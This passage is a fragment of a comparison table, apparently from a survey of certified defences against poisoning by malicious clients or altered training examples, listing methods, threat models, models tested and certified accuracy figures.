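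| Separate groups, Cao and colleagues | Whole clients | Number of malicious clients, with fixed identities | Image classifiers and a word-prediction model | 81% with 100 of 1,000 malicious | Yes, but small groups hide little |
| Client-level privacy, Xie and colleagues | Whole clients | Number of malicious clients | Small neural networks | Some two-digit MNIST predictions hold against about 4 of 200; accuracy without an attack is 97% | Only with proofs that hidden updates are short |
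| Privacy profiles (2026) | Training examples and the test input | Number of examples added or removed, and change to the test input | MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers | Not comparable, since it counts examples | Central training only |
| Combined divergences, Rose and Oprea | Training examples and the test input | Number of altered examples, and changes to features, labels and the test input | Models trained on noisy random subsets | Not comparable, since it counts examples | Central training only |
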